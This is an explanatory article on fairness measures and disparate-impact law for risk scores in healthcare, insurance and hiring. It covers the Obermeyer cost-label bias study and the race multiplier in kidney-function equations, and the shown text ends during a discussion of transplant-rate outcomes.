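# Fairness and disparate impact of individual risk scores in healthcare, insurance pricing and hiring

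## How a risk score becomes a decision, and how its fairness is measured

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely, or how costly, a future event is for a particular person. Hospitals score patients on their chance of lung cancer or heart disease, insurers score drivers on the claims they will probably make, and employers score applicants on the chance that they will do the job badly or leave early. The institution then uses the scores to rank people, select some of them or set each person's price.

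Disputes over the fairness of risk scores are about whether the scores, or the decisions institutions base on them, leave some groups worse off than others, and what would justify the difference. The people in each group usually share a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. People who call a score unfair can mean different things. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) sorts complaints about health care scores into four kinds: the use or omission of race in the formula, unequal decision rates across groups, unequal error rates, and a model that predicts the wrong thing.

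### From records to a score

An employer who wants to avoid hiring people who will soon leave might start with records of past employees. Each record contains inputs, such as years of experience or previous jobs, and a label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. Here the label is whether the employee left within a year. This is an imperfect measure of what the employer cares about, since some people who leave early were excellent and some who stay are not.

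A fitting procedure then looks for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the inputs. In logistic regression, a common method, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a predicted chance between 0 and 1. The procedure adjusts the weights until the predicted chances match the recorded outcomes as closely as that type of formula allows. Other methods use more complex formulas but also produce a predicted chance. A score of 0.4 for a new applicant means that about four in ten people with similar inputs left within the year, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would leave.

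*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) uses *X* for the inputs, *A* for the protected attribute, *Y* for the label (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and *R* for the score. The formula for *R* may or may not use *A*. Even if it leaves *A* out, scores can still differ between groups, because the inputs may be distributed differently in each group.

### From a score to a decision

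A risk score affects people only when someone acts on it, for example by setting a cut-off and treating people above it differently from people below it. Doctors do this when they recommend a scan to people whose risk of lung cancer exceeds a certain level. Coots and colleagues set the cut-off where the scan's expected harm equals its expected benefit. Suppose that scanning a person with cancer brings a benefit *B*, that scanning a person without it does harm *C*, and that the person's risk is *p*. The scan is worth doing on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). In this simple model, the recommended cut-off of 2%, which Coots and colleagues use as their example, implies that the benefit of scanning a person with cancer is about 49 times the harm of scanning a person without it.

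Some institutions have a fixed number of places to fill. A transplant service has a limited number of kidneys, and an employer may have a single vacancy. The institution then works down the ranking until the places run out, without needing to choose a cut-off. Only the order of the scores matters, and anyone who moves up the list pushes someone else down. By contrast, when scans are offered to patients above a cut-off, a larger supply could serve all of them, so a change that helps one patient need not harm another.

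Pricing uses the number itself. If a model estimates a driver's expected claims at $900 a year when the true figure is $600, that driver overpays, even if every other driver's estimate is too high by the same proportion and the ranking is therefore correct. Kallus and Zhou note that in lending, a predicted risk of default affects both whether a borrower gets a loan and the interest rate on it.

A high score also has opposite consequences in different fields. In a hospital it tends to bring help, such as a scan or a place in a program of extra care, so the patient a mistake harms most is usually a sick one whose score is too low. A score that is too high can also do harm, since a needless cancer scan can lead to a painful biopsy with complications of its own. In insurance a high score raises the price, so a customer whose score is too high overpays. In hiring a high risk score leads to rejection,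 so a capable applicant whose score is too high loses the job, while a score that is too low mainly hurts the employer. To tell whom an error hurts, one therefore needs to know what the institution does with the score as well as the statistics.

Unequal results can arise at several points in this process. The label may measure the intended outcome less well for one group, as when a model predicts spending on health care instead of the need for it. The data may be sparse or uneven. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, finds that automated hiring tools are designed with data that do not sufficiently reflect all workers. The inputs may include the protected attribute itself, or a permitted variable that gets part of its weight in the model by standing in for that attribute (proxy discrimination). A cut-off may be set at a level that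 few members of one group can meet, even though a slightly different one would serve the purpose as well. Finally, the people who receive the score may use it differently for different groups. Coots and colleagues report that researchers suspect a calculator that included race led doctors to counsel women of different races differently about vaginal birth after a cesarean.

### The basic measures, on invented figures

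Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the employer. The model gives each applicant one of three scores, and the employer hires everyone with the lowest score. Suppose also that we know how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, which is never the case in practice.

| Score (predicted chance of leaving within a year) | Decision | Group A: applicants | Group A: would leave | Group B: applicants | Group B: would leave |
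|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | hired | 300 | 30 | 180 | 18 |
| 40% | rejected | 400 | 160 | 440 | 176 |
| 70% | rejected | 300 | 210 | 380 | 266 |
| All | | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 460 |

The base rate is the share of people in a group who experience the predicted event. It is 40% in group A and 46% in group B.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the decision selects. In this example, 30% of group A and 18% of group B get a job. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 18/30, or 0.6. Neither calculation uses information about how the applicants would have performed.

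Error rates are computed separately within each group. The score flags a person when it falls on the side of the cut-off that predicts the event, and in this example the employer rejects everyone who is flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people who have or will have the outcome but whom the score fails to flag. The employer hires 30 of the 400 people in group A who would leave (7.5%) and 18 of the 460 in group B (3.9%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flags. The employer rejects 330 of the 600 applicants in group A who would stay (55%) and 378 of the 540 in group B (70%), so an applicant who would have stayed is more likely to be rejected in group B. With a cut-off *t*, the false positive rate is Pr[*R* ≥ *t* | *Y* = 0] and the false negative rate is Pr[*R* < *t* | *Y* = 1].

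Calibration within groups makes the reverse comparison, starting from the score. It requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group, or Pr[*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = a] = Pr[*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = b] for every score *r*. The invented model meets this requirement. Among people with a score of 40%, for example, 160 of 400 in group A and 176 of 440 in group B would leave, which is 40% in both groups. The model also meets the stricter condition in Kallus and Zhou's definition, that the shared average equal the score. Predictions can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still produce unequal error rates, a conflict that the debate over lung cancer screening illustrates.

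AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen person without it, with a tie counting as half. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. In the example, the AUC is 0.76 within group A and 0.73 within group B. AUC is convenient for comparing models because it needs no cut-off and does not depend on the base rate.

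However, comparing AUCs within groups can miss errors in ranking people from different groups against each other, and these people often compete for the same places. Kallus and Zhou tested this on records from the Framingham heart study, using a model with an AUC of 0.768 within each sex. The model ranked a random man with the coronary outcome above a random woman without it 79.5% of the time, but ranked a random woman with the outcome above a random man without it only 73.7% of the time. If a clinic allocated limited places by this ranking, women at real risk would lose out to men who were not at risk more often than the reverse.

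Some of these quantities measure the score, and others measure the decision made from it. If the invented employer relaxed the cut-off and also hired everyone with a score of 40%, the selection rates would become 70% and 62%, the impact ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.89, and the false positive rates would fall to 15% and 21%. Calibration and AUC would not change, because everyone's score would stay the same.

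A real employer would see only the top row of the table, because rejected applicants have no job to stay in or leave. It can compute selection rates for all applicants, but it can check calibration only among the people it hired and can at best estimate the error rates. Hospitals often have more complete outcome data, because an illness may be discovered whether or not the score flagged the patient.

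### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. An employer commits it by adding ten points to every woman's risk score, or by choosing a neutral-looking input to keep women out. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, and proving it does not require showing intent to discriminate.

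The second concept goes back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, and 13 of those 14 sued. Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company openly confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the operating departments. It had required a high school diploma for most other jobs since 1955. When it gave up open segregation, it extended the diploma rule to transfers out of Labor, and on the day the law took effect it added two aptitude tests for new recruits to any department except Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of all graduates. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions.

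The lower courts found no racial purpose behind the requirements, so the court of appeals allowed them. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white applicants, and the company had not shown that either was significantly related to successful job performance. The Court added that the law does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications and that it prohibits preferences for any group, majority or minority. An employer may therefore keep a test with unequal results if it is related to the work.

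The prohibitions on disparate treatment and disparate impact are meant to complement each other, but an employer who tries to avoid violating one can violate the other. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court found that the department lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit, and that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment. Anyone who adjusts a risk score for one group to even out the results faces the same difficulty.

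### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* did not specify how large a difference must be before it requires justification. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, set a working threshold in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard that as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for a substantially different rate of selection. In the table above, the rates of 30% and 18% give a ratio of 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. With group A's hires unchanged, the employer would have had to hire 240 people from group B instead of 180 to reach it.

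The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies' official questions and answers, describes the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", that keeps investigators' attention on serious discrepancies. Neither a ratio below 0.8 nor one above it settles whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully. A ratio below 0.8 does lead the agencies to expect evidence of validity, such as a study showing that the score predicts important elements of job performance.

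Small numbers are the usual reason to disregard a low ratio. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the rates are 15% and 10% and the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one woman in place of one man would have given women the higher rate. The agencies would not demand a validity study on that evidence alone. With large numbers, a high ratio can be misleading, because when nearly everyone passes, even a large proportional difference in rejection rates barely changes it. The EEOC document gives the hypothetical example of a rule against applicants with an arrest record that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people nationwide. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies would treat the rule as having an adverse impact. For large numbers of selections, the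 agencies therefore add a test of statistical significance. The gap in the invented table, 12 percentage points among 2,000 applicants, is more than six standard errors wide and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When a risk score is only one stage of hiring, the agencies look first at the whole process, from application to offer. If the final results show no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the score separately. Under the Uniform Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking applicants by score, if the ranking has a greater adverse impact. This is because a test may identify inadequate applicants without showing which of the others are better.

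The Guidelines' standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which argues that they are unconstitutional because they press employers toward decisions based on race. The opinion would limit disparate impact to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the broader doctrine as one of the few tools for holding employers to account when automated systems violate workers' rights. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's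 agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Rescinding the Guidelines would not by itself remove disparate impact from Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, along with the steps of proof that now govern lawsuits over hiring software.

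## A care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that hospitals used to find patients in need of extra care. The model left out race and predicted patients' costs about equally well for Black and White patients. It still put Black patients at a disadvantage, because they cost less than White patients who were equally ill. The label measured the wrong thing, a problem researchers call label bias.

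### The program and the score

Many American health systems run care-management programs for patients with complex chronic illnesses. Patients who enroll get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide which patients to invite. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

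The study covers insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital scored its patients every year, and those above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor information from their records and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

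The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers excluded race. They trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Predicting cost was a conventional choice. Obermeyer explains in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost efficiently summarizes a person's health needs, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used models by how accurately they predicted cost. The program also aimed to save money, among other things, so it made some sense to look for the patients who would cost the most.

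### Accurate for cost, biased for health

Whether a score is calibrated depends on the outcome it is compared with. When the outcome *Y* is an amount, calibration within groups requires Black and White patients with the same score to have the same average outcome, at every score *r*: E[*Y* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R* = *r*, White].

If *Y* is cost, the hospital's score roughly met this condition. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

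If *Y* is illness, the score failed. At the score's 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. Obermeyer and colleagues found a difference in blood sugar of a size that earlier research associates with a 30% difference in mortality.

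The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic illness leads to $3,000 of care a year for a White patient but only $2,400 for a Black patient, who gets less treatment for it. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give a score of $12,000 to White patients with four illnesses and to Black patients with five. Everyone with that score costs $12,000, so the score is calibrated for cost, but the Black patients are sicker. A more accurate cost model can't fix this, because the predictions are already perfect.

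Leaving out race doesn't fix the problem either. The hospital's model's inputs included the previous year's costs and procedures, which already reflected how much care each patient had managed to get. If the invented model used only the number of illnesses, it would give equally ill patients the same score, but its cost predictions would be too high for Black patients and too low for White ones. When two groups receive different amounts of care for the same illness, no score can be calibrated for both cost and illness. Milliman (2020) tested two models for Medicare patients that rely on diagnoses and reported no indication of racial bias. We would expect that result from this reasoning, but Milliman sells the models it tested.

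Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why Black patients received less care, but they suggest several causes. Poorer patients may have more trouble reaching a clinic or taking time away from work and children, even when they have insurance. Distrust and doctors' own biases may also contribute. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

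Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients qualified in a given year. By the impact ratio, which was about 0.63, White patients were the disadvantaged group. But Black patients overall averaged 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the difference in selection rates was too small to reflect that.

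### How many patients the bias affected

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the effect on enrollment. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

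The 46.5% measures how unequal the cut-off was, and hospitals should not expect a better model to reach it. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. It also only replaced White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off could not be moved up. When the researchers trained an actual model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group.

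### Changing the label

That model was one of three that Obermeyer and colleagues built from the hospital's data. They trained all three on two-thirds of the data, leaving out race, and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

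| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers conclude that all three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, while the racial make-up of the top group varies almost twofold between models. If a hospital switched the label from total cost to chronic conditions, its top group would account for about a quarter less of its future spending but about two-fifths more of its patients' illness.

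Predicting avoidable cost is a compromise that may suit the program's financial purpose better than predicting total cost. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who will need an expensive but unavoidable operation has a high total cost, but a care manager can do little to reduce it.

Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect way to measure illness, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The hospital's Black patients were sicker than its White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may still understate their illness. Labels in other fields, such as supervisors' ratings in hiring data, can have similar flaws.

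Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the model's maker, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The size of the reduction shows that the developers could remove most of the bias without adding race to the formula or adopting a new statistical technique, although some improvement on a measure of health is expected when the label includes health.

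### What doctors did with the score

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the product, defended it partly by telling Fierce Healthcare that the score is one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the most important is the doctor's knowledge of the patient (*New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). If doctors recognize sick patients whom the model scored too low, the bias in the score may matter less.

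The hospital's program enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of these patients were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the actual enrollment rates, would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black. The doctors' choices therefore raised the Black share by less than one percentage point, which is not statistically significant. If the doctors had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, the Black share would have been 26.9%. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of the original score, would have raised it to 29.2%.

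The doctors also did poorly at finding the sickest patients, regardless of race. The people who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, while a group of the same size with the worst predicted health would have had 7.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors because the simulations ignore practical limits on enrollment, such as which clinics took part and whether a patient lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have passed over some very sick patients whom they did not expect the program to help.

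### Need and benefit

Ranking patients by need makes sense if the neediest benefit most. Let *Y*(0) be the number of times a patient would go to the hospital without the program, and *Y*(1) the number with it. The expected benefit for a patient with inputs *X* is E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*], but a risk score estimates only something like E[*Y*(0) | *X*]. A patient whose high risk nurses cannot change gets a high score but does not benefit from the program. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume that benefit rises with need. They describe care-management programs as widely considered effective, but randomized trials since then have mostly been disappointing.

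The best-known trial tested a program in Camden, New Jersey, for patients with frequent hospital stays and complicated medical and social problems. Fewer than 0.5% of the city's residents were eligible, but they accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home, went with them to appointments, and helped them manage their medications and apply for benefits. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the program or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the program and 61.7% of those receiving usual care were readmitted. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from a 6-percentage-point reduction to an 8-percentage-point increase.

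The share of the program's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before, but the share fell by a similar amount among patients in usual care. Without that control group, the program would have looked like a success. People qualified when they were unusually ill, and many would have improved anyway, a pattern called regression to the mean. Scores that rely on recent spending have the same problem, because many patients who are expensive this year won't be next year.

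One possible explanation for the result is that the team did not deliver what it planned, since only 28% of patients had both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven. However, Finkelstein, Cantor and Gubb (2024), in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*, linked 561 of the participants to Medicaid records and found that the program had increased outpatient visits in the two weeks after discharge by 15 percentage points. Patients did get more coordinated care, but it did not keep them out of the hospital. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, do report fewer readmissions after 30 and 90 days with greater participation in the program. Most of these researchers worked for the organization that ran it, and the original trial was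 too small to measure effects within subgroups, so their result is more a reason for another trial than evidence that the program works.

The Camden program selected patients by their hospital stays and circumstances, but a much larger trial comes closer to using a cost score. *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (Duru, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) studied 93,379 people in the top 5% of spending who an insurer's models predicted would stay there. The insurer randomly selected 60% of trial enrollees and offered them help from a nurse, mostly by telephone. Over the next year, the offer made no significant difference to hospital admissions, emergency visits or cost. Only 26% of those offered help took part, but a further analysis found no significant effect on those who took part because of the offer. The researchers conclude that strengthening the program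 matters more than persuading more patients to join.

More intensive help may work for some patients. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (Rowe, Gulla and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of over $23,000 a year per patient from a randomized trial at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital network. According to Better Care Playbook's *Evidence and Insights from Implementing an Intensive Care Management Program*, the program is for patients in the top 0.5% of use and cost, who often rely on the emergency room instead of a regular doctor. Each patient has a team that includes a nurse, a behavioral health clinician and a community health worker, who will meet patients in shelters or on the street. In the original pilot, staff selected patients by reviewing their charts, so the result does not show that a score would have identified the people who benefited.

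Cost and hospital use can also be misleading measures of whether a program worked. *Utilization by High-Cost, High-Need Medicaid Patients Receiving Social Worker Care Coordination* (2026) describes a smaller trial in the same network, in which a machine-learning model selected the patients and social workers coordinated their care. Among the 252 patients analyzed, those with a social worker had about 0.4 more hospitalizations a year than the control group, relative to where each group started. Costs and emergency visits did not differ significantly. The paper suggests that patients may have been catching up on care they had missed. This is a guess, and the comparison is weaker because it excludes 49 patients who were assigned a social worker but never enrolled. If the guess is right, counting every hospital stay as a failure when evaluating a program is the same mistake as using low spending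 as a label for good health.

The patients whom the biased score passed over missed out on nurses' attention and extra appointments that were supposed to go to sicker people first. How much this harmed them is uncertain, because whether the extra care would have made them healthier depends on the program, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure that effect.

### Testing a label before building the model

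A hospital or developer has to choose a label before it has a score to check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method for comparing labels on a small sample of data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and reconstructs the record from them. The researchers train the network on increasingly large samples from one group and record how quickly the reconstruction error falls. They use the resulting curve to calculate a value, AEq, which estimates on a logarithmic scale how much data a model needs to learn that group's patterns.

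They then compare the values for Black and White patients whom a given label places at high risk. A large difference suggests that the label selects different kinds of patients in each group. The method is to choose the label with the smallest difference.

Gulamali and colleagues calculated AEq values for the three labels from the 2019 study, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black. For total cost, the values for high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47, or a factor of about 1.4 in the amount of data. The difference was also significant for avoidable cost, but for chronic conditions it was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the groups differed on all three labels, though least on chronic conditions.

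AEquity therefore picked the label that Obermeyer and colleagues' results favor, using about 3% of the data. But the answer to this test was already known, and a small difference in AEq does not prove that a label measures need. The difference would also be small for a label that overlooked the same illnesses in both groups, and it could be large for a good label if the groups really had different patterns of disease. The method also can't identify the cause of a difference.

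Gulamali and colleagues also applied AEq to a case without a known answer, predicting deaths in a national health survey. The AEq values of Black and White participants differed less for death within five years than for death within one year. The researchers switched to the five-year label and added more data from Black participants, which cut the difference in AUC between the groups by up to 80%. Because they made both changes at once, the label may account for only part of the improvement.

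In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) recommends a simpler check. He argues that public programs such as Medicare should require developers to state exactly what a model predicts, and should test the accuracy of that prediction on independent data, overall and in protected groups. The buyer would not need to see inside the model. Obermeyer has an interest here because he co-founded a company that offers such evaluations, though free of charge. An honestly labelled cost model would pass this test, as the hospital's roughly did, so the buyer would still have to ask whether it wants a prediction of cost.

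### The vendor and the regulators

The 2019 study did not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. UnitedHealth responded that the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but hospitals were using the score to find patients who needed help. Optum's *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk* also markets the product as a way to identify the people "who will benefit most" from care-management programs. Accurate predictions of cost do not support that claim about benefit.

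Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the hospital might have used the tool incorrectly, since good practice is to combine several kinds of information. New York's financial and health regulators held UnitedHealth responsible. In a letter of October 25, 2019, they told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, and called its results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not". In December, US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker asked federal agencies and five large health companies what they were doing about biased algorithms (Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*).

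Obermeyer and colleagues had hoped that the maker would include a better label in a future version. In the 2024 testimony, Obermeyer says that the senators' letters had a great impact, but that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and many developers still sell cost predictions as predictions of health needs. The testimony does not name products, so it does not show whether Optum changed its label.

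Regulators have since moved from individual products to general rules. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that in July 2024 New York's financial regulator told insurers to assess AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them, and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect on a demographic group. In 2022 the federal Department of Health and Human Services proposed a rule under Section 1557, the anti-discrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act, to prohibit discrimination through clinical algorithms. CHLPI's *Section 1557 Clinical Algorithms Comment* (2022), from a health law center at Harvard, cites algorithms that require Black patients to be sicker than White patients before they can get treatment for kidney disease or heart failure. The department issued the final rule in May 2024, with a section on "patient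 care decision support tools", which include clinical algorithms.

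## The kidney function equation and the transplant waiting list

For two decades, doctors estimated kidney function with equations that included race, unlike the hospital's cost score, which put Black patients at a disadvantage even though its developers had left race out. The equations multiplied the result for every Black patient by a fixed number above 1, which made the patient's kidneys look healthier and could delay a place on the transplant waiting list. The US transplant system banned these equations from its decisions in 2022 and then ordered hospitals to restore the waiting time Black patients had lost. Some researchers maintain that the multiplier was roughly correct.

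### What the equation estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a rate of around 100, and a lower number means worse kidney function. Measuring GFR directly is difficult, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Muscle produces creatinine, so the same level can mean different things in different people, and the equations that calculate the estimated GFR (eGFR) also take account of age and sex. The eGFR describes a patient's present condition instead of predicting a future event, but doctors use it much like a risk score, with cut-offs for diagnosis, referral and transplant listing.

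*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the race multiplier to MDRD, the first widely used equation, published in 1999. MDRD's developers justified the multiplier by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. MDRD raised a Black patient's result by 21%. Its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, raised it by 16%, and a 2012 version that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, raised it by 8%.

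### One patient, with and without the multiplier

In the United States, a patient with failing kidneys begins to collect waiting time when GFR falls to 20 or when dialysis starts. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney.

Suppose a Black woman has regular blood tests, and her estimate without the multiplier falls by 2 points a year. The figures are invented.

| Blood test | eGFR without the multiplier | eGFR with the 21% multiplier |
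|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| January 2016 | 20.0 | 24.2 |
| January 2017 | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| October 2017 | 16.5 | 20.0 |

A White woman of the same age with the same creatinine levels would qualify in January 2016. The Black woman doesn't qualify until October 2017, when her unadjusted estimate falls to 20/1.21, or about 16.5, so she loses 21 months. She would lose about 17 months with the 16% multiplier and about nine with the 8% multiplier.

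The loss is greater when the disease advances slowly. If her estimate had fallen by only 1 point a year, she would have lost three and a half years to the 21% multiplier. But if she had started dialysis in March 2016, she would have lost only two months, because her waiting time would have begun with dialysis anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* puts the average wait for a kidney at three to five years, so a delay of a year or two is substantial.

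### Restoring the lost time

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force on race in the equation. In 2021 the task force recommended removing race, and a new version of CKD-EPI without it appeared the same year. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for allocating organs, has prohibited race-based estimates for transplant purposes since July 27, 2022. Hospitals may use any formula without a race variable (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

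The ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost under the old equations. The OPTN board voted unanimously in December 2022 to backdate the waiting times of affected Black candidates, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* by UNOS, which ran the network for the government. The order took effect on January 5, 2023, and gave every kidney transplant program a year to notify its candidates, search for those who qualified and apply for the waiting time credits.

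A candidate gets a credit only if the program documents that the candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test. According to a policy notice from OPTN (2025), the evidence can be an old report that gives separate values for Black and non-Black patients, or a recalculation without race. The woman in the example would recover all 21 months if her hospital found the January 2016 report, but nine months if it found only the one from January 2017.

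### What happened to transplant rates

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the order in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using national data on 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. Credits went to 21,119 candidates, with a median gain of 1.7 years (HealthDay, 2026). The credits totaled 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 years per credited candidate, so some patients recovered far more than the median.

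The credits were not assigned at random, so the researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a policy, then tests whether the rate jumps when the policy begins and how it moves afterward. Among Black candidates, the transplant rate jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then fell by 0.10 each month. Among all other candidates, it changed by 0.6, which is not statistically significant, and then fell at the same pace. By June 2025, the monthly declines would add up to about 3 transplants per 1,000 listings. Because the declines were equal in both groups, they did not erase Black candidates' gain relative to others.

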